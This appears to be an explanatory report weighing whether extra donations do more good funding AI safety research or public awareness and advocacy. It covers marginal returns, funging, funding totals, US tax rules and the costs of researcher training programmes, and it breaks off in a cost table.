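# Funding AI safety researchers or funding public awareness: which does more per extra dollar?

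## What is being compared, and what does impact per extra dollar mean?

Private donors fund part of the work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which range from misuse to human extinction. Some of their money goes to safety research, meaning technical work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and understandable. Some goes to making the public and its representatives aware of the risks. Donors disagree about which use does more good, partly because they mean different things by "research", "awareness" and "more good".

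A donor with $100,000 could help a small research group hire another person or pay for a series of videos about AI risk. The donor wants to know which gift would reduce the risk more. That depends on what each gift would lead to and on what would have happened if the donor had kept the money.

### What the money pays for

Safety researchers study how AI systems behave and how people might control them. Some examine a model's internal computations to work out what it is doing, some write tests for dangerous abilities, and some design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. Policy research, the study of what rules governments could adopt and enforce, is a separate line of work.

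Public outreach tries to change what the general public knows or thinks about AI risk, through videos, books, advertising, press work and protests. People often also use "outreach" for policy advocacy and recruitment. Policy advocates press lawmakers or officials for particular measures, and much of their work doesn't involve the public. For example, a meeting with a legislator's staff can change a bill that voters haven't heard of. Recruitment outreach, such as university talks and introductory courses, tries to turn students and engineers into safety researchers, so money given to it counts as research funding even when it pays for a video. One video may serve all three purposes, but a donor estimating its effects should not credit both the researchers it recruits and the voters it reaches to "awareness".

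US law also treats these activities differently. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) non-profit are tax-deductible, but the organisation may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) non-profit may lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. A super PAC, a type of political committee, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

### How each route is supposed to work, and where it can fail

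On the research route, money pays researchers to produce findings, which AI companies then use in the systems they build. Hiring can be the first obstacle. If the field is talent-constrained, meaning that a lack of suitable people or mentors limits its growth more than a lack of money does, extra dollars buy little. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the organisation, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, faced this problem in its early AI safety funding, along with a lack of clarity about strategy.

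Good researchers may still produce findings that do not matter. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, a short investigation for the crowdfunding platform Manifund, cautions that methods that make today's models safer may not work on more capable ones without further effort. It adds that experiments on the most powerful systems need so much computing power that companies have an advantage over non-profits. Some findings also help developers make models more capable, which may cancel the benefit. A company can also decide not to use a sound result because the safeguard costs money or slows a release.

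The outreach route has more steps. A campaign has to get people's attention, change their beliefs, turn those beliefs into political pressure, and get rules that companies obey. People may scroll past a campaign video, or the viewers may already agree with it. Viewers may come away worried but still vote on housing and taxes because the issue lacks salience, meaning how much it matters to people when they vote or act, not which side they take. Politicians who feel pressure may pass a weak or badly aimed law.

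A good law can also fail if regulators can't carry it out. Founders Pledge argues that government bodies that test AI models have the authority to examine the most advanced systems but don't yet have the means to test for the right risks or compare results, and that without those means mandates produce only an appearance of safety. The effect of a donation to outreach therefore depends on the competence of a regulator several steps later in the causal chain.

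If a visible AI incident is going to make companies, governments or the public take the risk more seriously, some of the concern that a campaign produces would have arisen without the campaign. Research similarly adds less when a company would have made the same discovery a few months later.

The routes also depend on each other. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* divides the field into "guarding", which covers tests, audits and policy work meant to stop unsafe models from going ahead, and "robustness", which covers the techniques that would make models safe enough to pass. Guarding may give robustness researchers more time, and their work gives regulators safeguards to require. A law requiring safeguards does little good if nobody has invented them, and inventing them does little good if no company has a reason to use them. So a dollar's effect on either side depends partly on how much the other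 side already has.

### The next dollar and the average dollar

Donors cannot change what earlier gifts did, so the relevant measure is marginal impact, the good done by the next dollar. This can differ a lot from the average good done by all dollars so far. GiveWell (2021), which publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for global health charities, explains the difference with an invented case. A charity can spend $1 million on mosquito nets where malaria is worst and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It can then spend another $2 million in areas with less malaria and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average cost across the whole programme is about $6,700 per life saved, but for anyone who gives after the first $1 million, the cost is $8,000.

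The rising price is an example of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each extra dollar does less. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, says in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically. If so, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, and an extra dollar does half as much once the budget has doubled.

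In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell. Both organisations had lowered the cost-effectiveness they require of a grant that year because they had more money to place and had to accept weaker opportunities. GiveWell's threshold fell from eight times its benchmark to six, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026).

Room for more funding is the amount an organisation or field can still use before the return falls sharply. *Forethought has room for more funding* describes a research group that, midway through a hiring round, expected it might want to make offers to more people than it could pay. Its next dollars would have gone to researchers it had already judged good enough. A group with money in the bank and no such candidates could be just as good on average but achieve much less with the donor's $100,000.

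### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Measuring the marginal return directly is hard, so many donors break it into parts. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* looks for problems that are important (many individuals affected, or deeply affected), neglected (few others working on them) and tractable (a funder could contribute to real progress). 80,000 Hours, which uses the words "scale" and "solvability" for the first and last of these, turns the test into arithmetic:

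good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving good done per dollar. The last factor, neglectedness, equals one divided by the money already in the field, because a dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a large one.

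Research and outreach aim to reduce the same risk, and a given reduction is worth the same whichever achieves it, so the problem's importance doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose that doubling either budget would lower the risk by the same amount, and that the outreach budget were a tenth of the research budget. A dollar of outreach would then do ten times as much as a dollar of research. But this conclusion depends on the assumption about doubling, and nobody has measured what doubling either budget would do.

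The answer also depends on how each field is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. Outreach looks tiny if it includes only campaigns about human extinction, and much larger if it includes all the press coverage that already makes people worry about AI. Research looks smaller if the donor leaves out the safety teams inside companies.

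Even with agreed boundaries, neglectedness is only a proxy for the marginal return. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes this case with a small model. Let *r* be the money a cause already receives, *k* the importance and tractability that the donor can see, and *u* the part the donor can't see. If good done grows with the logarithm of *r*, the next dollar does (*k* + *u*) ÷ *r* units of good. A small *r* raises this figure, but it is also a bad sign if other funders know something about *u*, because they will have avoided causes where *u* is low. In the extreme case, where all the other funders share the donor's values and judge well, they move money around until the last dollar does equal good in every cause they fund. Neglectedness then doesn't predict marginal impact among the funded causes, and the causes with no money are the worst.

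A donor therefore wants a cause that others neglect for bad reasons, as 80,000 Hours also notes. For instance, other funders might care less about future generations than the donor does, and their absence would then be little evidence about whether the work succeeds. The neglect of outreach is an opportunity if large funders have given it little because research is easier for them to judge, but a warning if they have looked at campaigns closely and expect them to fail or backfire. The size of the budget doesn't show which of these is true.

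Returns need not diminish, either. Competition pushes firms to expand until further growth is unprofitable, but charities face no such pressure, since few donors can spot increasing returns and move their money accordingly. Politics may be the clearest case. A bill needs a majority, so under complete certainty, persuading voters achieves nothing until the campaign wins the deciding vote, and persuading more voters after that adds nothing. Real campaigners don't know which vote will be decisive, so the expected value is spread over many dollars. *Against neglectedness* raises a related objection about causes in which progress does little good until someone combines all the pieces at the end. Some safety research may be like this, since half a method for controlling a very capable system might be worth much less than half as much as the complete method.

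### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a gift and what would have happened without it. The main complication is other donors. If a second funder would otherwise have paid for the project, the gift frees that funder's money for its next-best use. GiveWell calls this funging, from "fungibility".

Suppose the donor gives the $100,000 to a research project, and a large funder would otherwise have covered 70% of it. Only 30% of the work depends on the donor. The other 70% of the gift in effect goes to whatever the large funder does with the money it has saved:

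effect of the gift = 0.3 × value of this grant + 0.7 × value of the funder's next-best grant

Suppose the research grant does 10 units of good per dollar, or 1,000,000 units in all. If the funder's next-best grant does 8 units per dollar, the gift achieves 300,000 + 560,000 = 860,000 units, so funging reduces its impact only slightly. If the next-best grant does only 2 units per dollar, the total falls to 440,000. An outreach project that does 5 units per dollar, and that no other funder would support, achieves 500,000 units. That is less than the research grant achieves in the first case but more than it achieves in the second, even though the outreach project does half as much good per dollar before funging is counted. The calculation is the same if 70% is the chance that the funder would have paid for everything.

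The 0.7 is usually a guess. In *Revisiting leverage* (2018), GiveWell estimated about a 70% chance that a marginal round of seasonal malaria medicine would go unfunded without its recommended charity. For a marginal distribution of bednets, the estimate was only about 40%, because bednets had more alternative funders. GiveWell called such probabilities challenging to estimate, even though it could check what had happened to distributions that its charity had considered but not funded.

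A donation can also do more good by influencing how others spend their money, which GiveWell calls leverage. In its made-up example, a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so the charity can claim 750 lives for its $5,000. The case for outreach relies heavily on the hope of leverage, since a campaign costs little compared with the public budgets and company spending it might redirect. But it is easy to forget to subtract the good that the redirected money would have done anyway. abrahamrowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, points out that moving $1 million from a use worth 95 units per dollar to one worth 105 achieves exactly as much as moving it from a worthless use to one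 worth 10. He accepts that the effect on people's work complicates this calculation. If the gift draws a skilled researcher or campaigner away from other good work, that work is lost, and where talent is scarcer than money the loss can matter more than the money spent.

Projects can be delayed when every funder takes funging into account. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. A donor who pays first may fund a project that would eventually have been funded anyway, but still do real good by letting it start months earlier.

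### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

For donors to global health, GiveWell estimates that saving a life through its top charities cost between $3,500 and $5,500, on average, over 2022 to 2024. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI safety organisations. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked members of an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, whether any such analysis existed. He was looking for estimates such as that giving $10 million to a particular organisation would cut the risk of extinction from AI by 2035 by 0.01 to 0.1%.

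Michael Dickens, who offers to build estimates of this sort on commission, answered that nobody could reach such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He thought rough models were possible, and Nuño Sempere had made some in 2021, but readers would dispute the inputs, and changing them would radically change the results. Dickens still thought people should make more of these estimates. A later attempt, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, values an extra early-career researcher at the equivalent of a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. Its author endorses the figure only as an illustration of what one set of assumptions implies.

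Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, added that the field moves too fast. Research areas go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. GiveWell, by contrast, relies on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. She also doubted that many small and mid-sized donors would act on the estimates.

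These are good reasons to distrust a published number, but they don't fully explain why nobody publishes one, because private advisers do make such estimates. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, told the forum that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested that Longview and Open Philanthropy don't publish theirs because they will attract money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism. The field is also small enough for opinions to travel by word of mouth, and an analyst who criticises an organisation in print will keep meeting its staff. The donor with exactly $100,000 is at the threshold for Longview's advice, and most people with less have to decide without it.

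Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, thought any attempt at a single ranking would fail because donors disagree on fundamental questions. He thought it more promising to state a worldview first and then estimate what an extra million dollars would do if that worldview were right. Little of this work exists. By April 2026, Chen could point to one published analysis from Manifund, on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTubers, with no others in preparation. Analysts who study only one kind of funding use their own units. One is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, which is a minute of watched video weighted for the audience, the clarity of the message and how well it fits what the donor wants said. Another is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year of research weighted for the researcher's ability and the relevance of the work. There is no agreed rate for converting one into the other.

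Instead of an evaluator, donors have guides written by individuals. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025) went through organisations one by one. He had already served as a recommender for a large fund, which that year had more high-quality applications than it could support. A new platform may eventually help. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces public funding infrastructure for the field, starting with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000.

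For now, a donor who finds a promising unfunded project cannot easily tell whether the large funders overlooked it or rejected it for good reason. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* calls this adverse selection. It was intended to rank organisations, but about twenty hours of work did not produce a ranking even of the six that were seeking donations. Applicants may be no better informed. The director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, said he did not know "what criteria or measurement system they're using".

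## How much money does each route have, and how much is coming?

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety and closely related work. The largest recent gifts to outreach and policy advocacy are in the tens of millions. This difference makes outreach look neglected, but part of it comes from tax law and large funders' fear for their reputations rather than from judgements about what works. Founders and employees of AI companies have promised hundreds of billions more to good causes, but nobody knows how much of that will go to either route, or when.

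### Money for safety research

Coefficient Giving is the field's largest private funder. Its publication *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Not all of this pays for research, since field-building includes training and recruiting new people, and one commitment can cover several years of work.

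Individual grants have grown too. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. It has also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

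Other private funders are smaller. Longview Philanthropy says it directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Tallinn's priorities include legal limits on AI development as well as technical work, so not all of the fund's money counts as research funding.

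Adding these sums together could count some money twice, because the same dollar can appear in both a funder's total and a research group's. The research group FAR.AI, for example, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's main supporters.

Governments have put in less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, a funding programme that began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It had reached £27 million when the institute announced the first 60 grants. The whole programme is about the size of Redwood's 2025 grant.

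The totals above exclude the safety researchers whom AI companies employ themselves. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a charitable fund in October 2026, it said its safety research would continue inside the company, as Olson reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026).

It is harder to say how much the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, will give to AI safety. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that it had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. Only some of that would go to AI safety, because the foundation also funds life sciences, community groups and work on AI's economic effects. Its "AI resilience" programme includes the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. An outside estimate of that programme's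 2026 budget is $250 million, and only part of it would pay for safety research in the sense used here.

### Money for outreach and advocacy

The biggest recent gift on this side came from the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. Public First Action is an advocacy group tied to two super PACs, one Democratic and one Republican. Both plan to back candidates who support AI safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, as Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July.

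These gifts pay for a particular message. Anthropic lists the policies the group supports: transparency about how companies manage risk, a strong federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The list doesn't include a halt to AI development. Anthropic later gave the group more money to make AI policy a more prominent issue, and its announcement put much of the emphasis on keeping America ahead of authoritarian rivals. Donors who want the public to hear about human extinction therefore have reason to hesitate before counting this money as spent on their cause.

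A Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement also plans to fund coverage of AI, according to Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026). Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) lists "AI literacy and public understanding" as one of three purposes of a $50 million programme by the OpenAI non-profit, alongside community innovation and economic opportunity. Teaching people to understand AI may not make them more aware of its dangers, so little of the $50 million may count as outreach about risk.

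Campaign groups that speak directly about catastrophe mostly have less money. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, says it has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. It has been accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Some donors who follow PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, think it is short of money. They are less sure about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old alignment research group that now does much of its work in advocacy. The Future of Life Institute is the main exception, because Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a very large gift in 2021.

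Companies on the other side of these debates can spend far more. Investors and executives put more than $100 million into a super PAC network that favours lighter regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Meta has planned another $65 million for super PACs that back AI-friendly candidates for state office. The campaign group Issue One found that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, or about $320,000 for each day Congress sat. The biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent about $310,000 on lobbying in the whole year. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets eight companies against one group, and much of the companies' lobbying presumably had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But even a tenth of their total would be more than ten times what the safety group spent.

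The main figures are below. They mix yearly totals with single gifts, and some of them overlap.

| Recipient or funder | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security, field-building | $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving: the same work | over $1 billion expected | 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | November 2025 grant | Smith |
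| Redwood Research | over $70 million recommended | two years from 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | over $30 million | 2025 commitments | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | total since July 2025 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Public First Action, from Anthropic | $20 million | February 2026 gift | Axios |
| AI journalism | $10 million | planned, October 2026 | Tani |
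| Super PAC network for lighter AI regulation | over $100 million | 2025 launch | Center for AI Safety |

The $20 million for Public First Action, Amodei's $1 million and the $10 million for journalism add up to $31 million. Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026 is more than thirty times that. If doubling either budget reduced the risk by the same amount, a dollar of outreach would reduce it more than thirty times as much as a dollar of research. The real ratio of budgets must be smaller, because the $31 million leaves out the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's later gift and all the smaller campaigns.

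### The totals that critics publish

Opponents of AI regulation often describe a far richer movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology, has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt, and traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism. Fortune (2025) reported that she put those donors' total at more than $1 billion. That total includes money for studying existential risk as well as for reducing it by other means, so it doesn't measure how much anyone has spent on changing public opinion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

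Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reproduces a larger count by another critic, the Bull Moose Project. The group claims that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. It also counts more than $611 million in political donations. The $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI. Smith puts Coefficient Giving's lifetime total at $7 billion for all causes, and Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share of the giving by its main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, has gone to global health.

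### Why the money leans towards research

The pattern exists partly because the field's first organisations treated advanced AI as a technical problem. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, contrasts the field with campaigns on climate change and animal welfare, whose leaders presented their issues as social problems early on and built mass movements around them. People concerned about extreme AI risk instead built an elite-led project with close ties to a few major donors and to the AI companies. Donors who came in through that community were more likely to know researchers than campaigners.

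Tax law has a similar effect, at least for lobbying and elections. A 501(c)(3) may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. If it breaks these rules, it can lose its tax exemption and may owe extra taxes. A 501(c)(4) may do some election work as long as social welfare remains its primary purpose, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

For a rich donor the difference is large. From 2026, federal law gives no deduction for the part of a person's yearly charitable giving that falls below 0.5% of income, and it caps the benefit for top earners at 35%. If the donor makes no other charitable gifts that year:

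cost to the donor = gift − 35% × (gift − 0.5% of income)

Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3). The first $25,000 earns no deduction. The other $975,000 saves 35% in tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. At the same cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). Since $1 million is about 1.52 times that amount, each dollar given to the 501(c)(4) has to do about 52% more good than a dollar given to the 501(c)(3) to be the better choice.

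Advocacy's tax disadvantage is smaller for smaller gifts. If the same person gives $100,000, the deduction saves $26,250 and the gift costs $73,750, so advocacy has to do about 36% more good per dollar to match it. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 saves nothing, because the gift doesn't exceed the 0.5% floor. State taxes can widen the gap for donors in high-tax states.

Gifts of shares follow different rules, which matters because most of the new AI wealth is in shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Asterisk that donors who give highly appreciated stock to charity avoid capital gains tax on it as well as getting the deduction. A company match can matter even more. One Anthropic programme for early employees added three dollars for each dollar donated, according to Olson. Most companies' matching programmes exclude 501(c)(4)s. If that one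 did too, a charity received four dollars for every dollar a lobbying group would have received from the same donation. Before counting tax differences, advocacy would have needed to do four times as much good per dollar received to match the charity.

These penalties mostly don't apply to public outreach. A 501(c)(3) can make videos, publish books and warn people about extinction, and several of the groups that press for a halt are 501(c)(3)s. Tax law can therefore help explain why lobbying is short of money, but not why outreach such as a YouTube channel would be.

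US private foundations can fund 501(c)(4)s only for non-partisan work and must follow burdensome oversight rules to do so. Most donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose recipients later, don't fund 501(c)(4)s. Individuals who give their own money directly can fund work that these institutions can't.

Large funders also have reputations to protect. Coefficient Giving supports global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety, and a political attack over AI could hurt all of that work. Smith notes that its association with effective altruism has already made it a target for people in the industry who think safety fears are overstated. Tuna and Moskovitz owned an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle that year to dispel any perception of a conflict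 of interest, according to Forbes India. Funding campaigns that call particular companies dangerous would raise that suspicion again.

Individual donors still face some of this problem. The names of people who give to candidates and super PACs are public, so an unpopular donor can harm the candidate they mean to help. The law also limits direct gifts to candidates, and donors must be US citizens or permanent residents.

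Some advocates of political giving have overstated how far Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, avoids policy. They claimed that only three of the 158 AI grants it listed for 2025 were for policy work. They got this number by searching the grant database for the word "policy", and readers soon found grants the search had missed. These included grants of more than $1 million to GovAI, the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, the Center for a New American Security, Global Shield and a centre that supports AI journalism. The list was also incomplete, and a count that included a second fund found 226 grants.

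Coefficient Giving does fund policy research and expert advice much more readily than lobbying. The recipients that readers added appear to be 501(c)(3)s, and the one notable 501(c)(4) grant in the database was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. Coefficient Giving's policy funding may also grow. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, it said it expected to give more in that area during the year, and it has since hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

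### The fortunes that AI companies are creating

In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

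About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their gifts of shares, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Together, these gifts, the founders' pledge and the new fund set aside about 20% of the company's shares for public benefit, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). That is roughly $300 billion at the listing valuation. Subtracting the founders' share and the fund leaves about $113 billion from employees and the company's matching. This estimate is imprecise because the 20% is rounded and each percentage point is worth $15 billion.

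The Public Benefit Fund may do little for either route. Anthropic has said it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country, which rules out much policy advocacy. The fund could still pay for research and perhaps for public education, but the purpose Anthropic has singled out is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. The plan needed shareholder approval, and Anthropic announced it without a timetable for payments or rules on who could apply, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The board can choose to add another 2% of the shares for each 50% rise in the company's value above some baseline.

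The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. In July 2026, Berger estimated that the foundation and Anthropic's donors together had perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets, with roughly half belonging to the foundation. Olson's figure is probably lower because it uses an older valuation of OpenAI.

The most widely quoted forecast starts from Berger's $400 billion. If the owners spend 10% of it each year, new giving comes to about $40 billion annually, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That sum would be spread across all causes and would be less than a tenth of existing US charitable giving, which is around $600 billion a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the forecast is a modelled projection and not a commitment. Berger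 told Asterisk that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than the single figure suggests.

### From a pledge to a grant

Most of this money isn't available yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may fall before then. Some people may also break promises they made before the listing, a concern raised in *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth*.

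Shares that people have already donated can also remain in a fund instead of reaching charities. US donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out only about a quarter of it in a typical year, according to Fortune (2026). Berger remembered the rate as about 20% and thought the problem was modest. Reich was more worried, because the law sets no minimum payout for these funds and the firms that run them earn fees on whatever stays invested. Donors also vary widely around the average, with some emptying their accounts within a few years and others leaving the money there for life. Private foundations must pay out 5% a year, and many treat that as the normal rate.

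Reich thinks the $40 billion may be far too high for another reason. In earlier waves of wealth, he said, rich people gave away about 1 to 1.5% a year, not 10%. But he also thinks the figure could be far too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to give before then.

AI safety has to compete for this money with everything else these donors care about. Anti-poverty and animal welfare charities have been preparing for the same money, and Coefficient Giving was on track to spend about $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. It committed $1 billion to GiveWell partly to prepare for more donors. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell expected its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion that year, up from $418 million in 2025. Berger expects historically large increases in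 funding for AI safety, but he thinks the new donors will follow the advice of organisations like his well under half the time.

The uncertainty comes from multiplying three numbers that nobody knows well:

new money for AI safety each year = philanthropic assets × share paid out each year × share that goes to AI safety

If donors with $400 billion in assets paid out 10% a year and gave 10% of that to AI safety, the field would gain $4 billion a year, about four times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A 5% payout with a 5% share for AI safety would bring in $1 billion a year, and a 1.5% payout with the same share would bring in $300 million. The 10% and 5% shares are invented, because no survey or binding pledge shows what the real share will be.

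More money would not necessarily reach good projects quickly. Coefficient Giving says that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its growth, and that it will keep turning down some good proposals. It also says that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than one in two years. This favours donors who can give before the lock-up ends, whichever route they fund.

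The new money may still leave some kinds of outreach as short of money as before. Shares donated through foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching will go more easily to laboratories and educational charities than to lobbyists. Much of the wealth will also depend on the share prices of the companies that safety groups are supposed to watch. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative of frontier AI valuations". If share prices fell sharply, safety groups would lose income. A campaign that succeeded in slowing the companies down could therefore reduce the funding for later campaigns.

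## What does a dollar buy when it pays for researchers?

A donor can pay an independent safety researcher for about $80,000 a year, or add a fellow to the field's largest training programme for about $41,000. What the money achieves is much harder to estimate, because the programmes produced or commissioned most of the figures on results, and the evaluations described here had no control group. The price of some research may also soon fall, because AI systems have begun to do parts of it.

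### Salaries and individual grants

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) puts the cost of a junior researcher working alone at about $60,000 a year. It puts base salaries for technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000, and equity could bring the total at OpenAI or Anthropic to about $1 million. A non-profit that wants experienced people has to compete with those offers, and it also pays for managers, offices and computing. In its models, the Center for AI Safety put the cost of funding one talented scientist for a year at $500,000.

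Grants to individuals cost less. Arb Research estimated that a year of a researcher's work cost about $80,000, and a year of "upskilling", in which someone studies to become a researcher, cost $53,000. Its estimates came from the database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to AI safety projects. EA Funds, which ran the fund, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000.

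All of these sums buy working time, which may not lead to useful findings. Arb Research decided not to judge the quality of anyone's research. EA Funds expects most grants from the fund's successor to return little or nothing, and relies on rare successes to make up for the rest. If that is right, a donor who backs two or three individuals will probably see no large result, even if the grants were good bets.

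### Training programmes

MATS is a 10-to-12-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS during a fundraiser in November 2025, said that each additional fellow cost $40,800. He also said that 80% of fellows from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded organisations or teams in the field. By the time it called for summer 2026 applicants, MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers.

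The 80% is MATS's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of these people would have worked on AI safety anyway. A survey of former fellows in late 2025 has the same problem. MATS received 123 replies and warns that they came mostly from engaged and successful people. In the programme's sixth round, 64% of respondents from one group and 83% from another had published since. In the eighth round, whose fellows had had less time to publish, the figures were 40% and 33%. The employment figures look unreliable, because in several groups nearly everyone is counted as an employee of both an AI safety organisation and a leading AI company.

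The survey also asked how MATS had helped, and 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better résumé or reference may only decide which of two good candidates gets a job, in which case the field gains less than the fellow does.

AI Safety Camp is cheaper. It puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research traced 101 people from three of the camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before. It then set aside those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, whom the camp had plausibly moved into safety research. Arb Research settled on a range of 5 to 10%, and divided the proposed budget by the number of new researchers:

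cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × share who become researchers)

With about 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the cost could be anywhere from $6,000 to $60,000. The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle combinations. A survey by Arb Research supports a much higher cost. Four of the 24 people who replied said the camp had been pivotal. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the share is four in 249, or 1.6%, and the cost rises to between $37,500 and $187,500. For most of that range, the camp is no longer cheaper than a year's upskilling grant.

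The camp's organisers commissioned the evaluation, and Arb Research notes that people who apply are already interested in AI safety. It would help to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS could do this now, because it had 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026.

The table shows what $100,000 would buy at these prices. The salary row leaves out overheads.

| What the donor pays for | Price | What $100,000 buys | Source |
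|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at a private organisation | $200,000–300,000 a year (2024) | 4 to 6 months | Arb Research |
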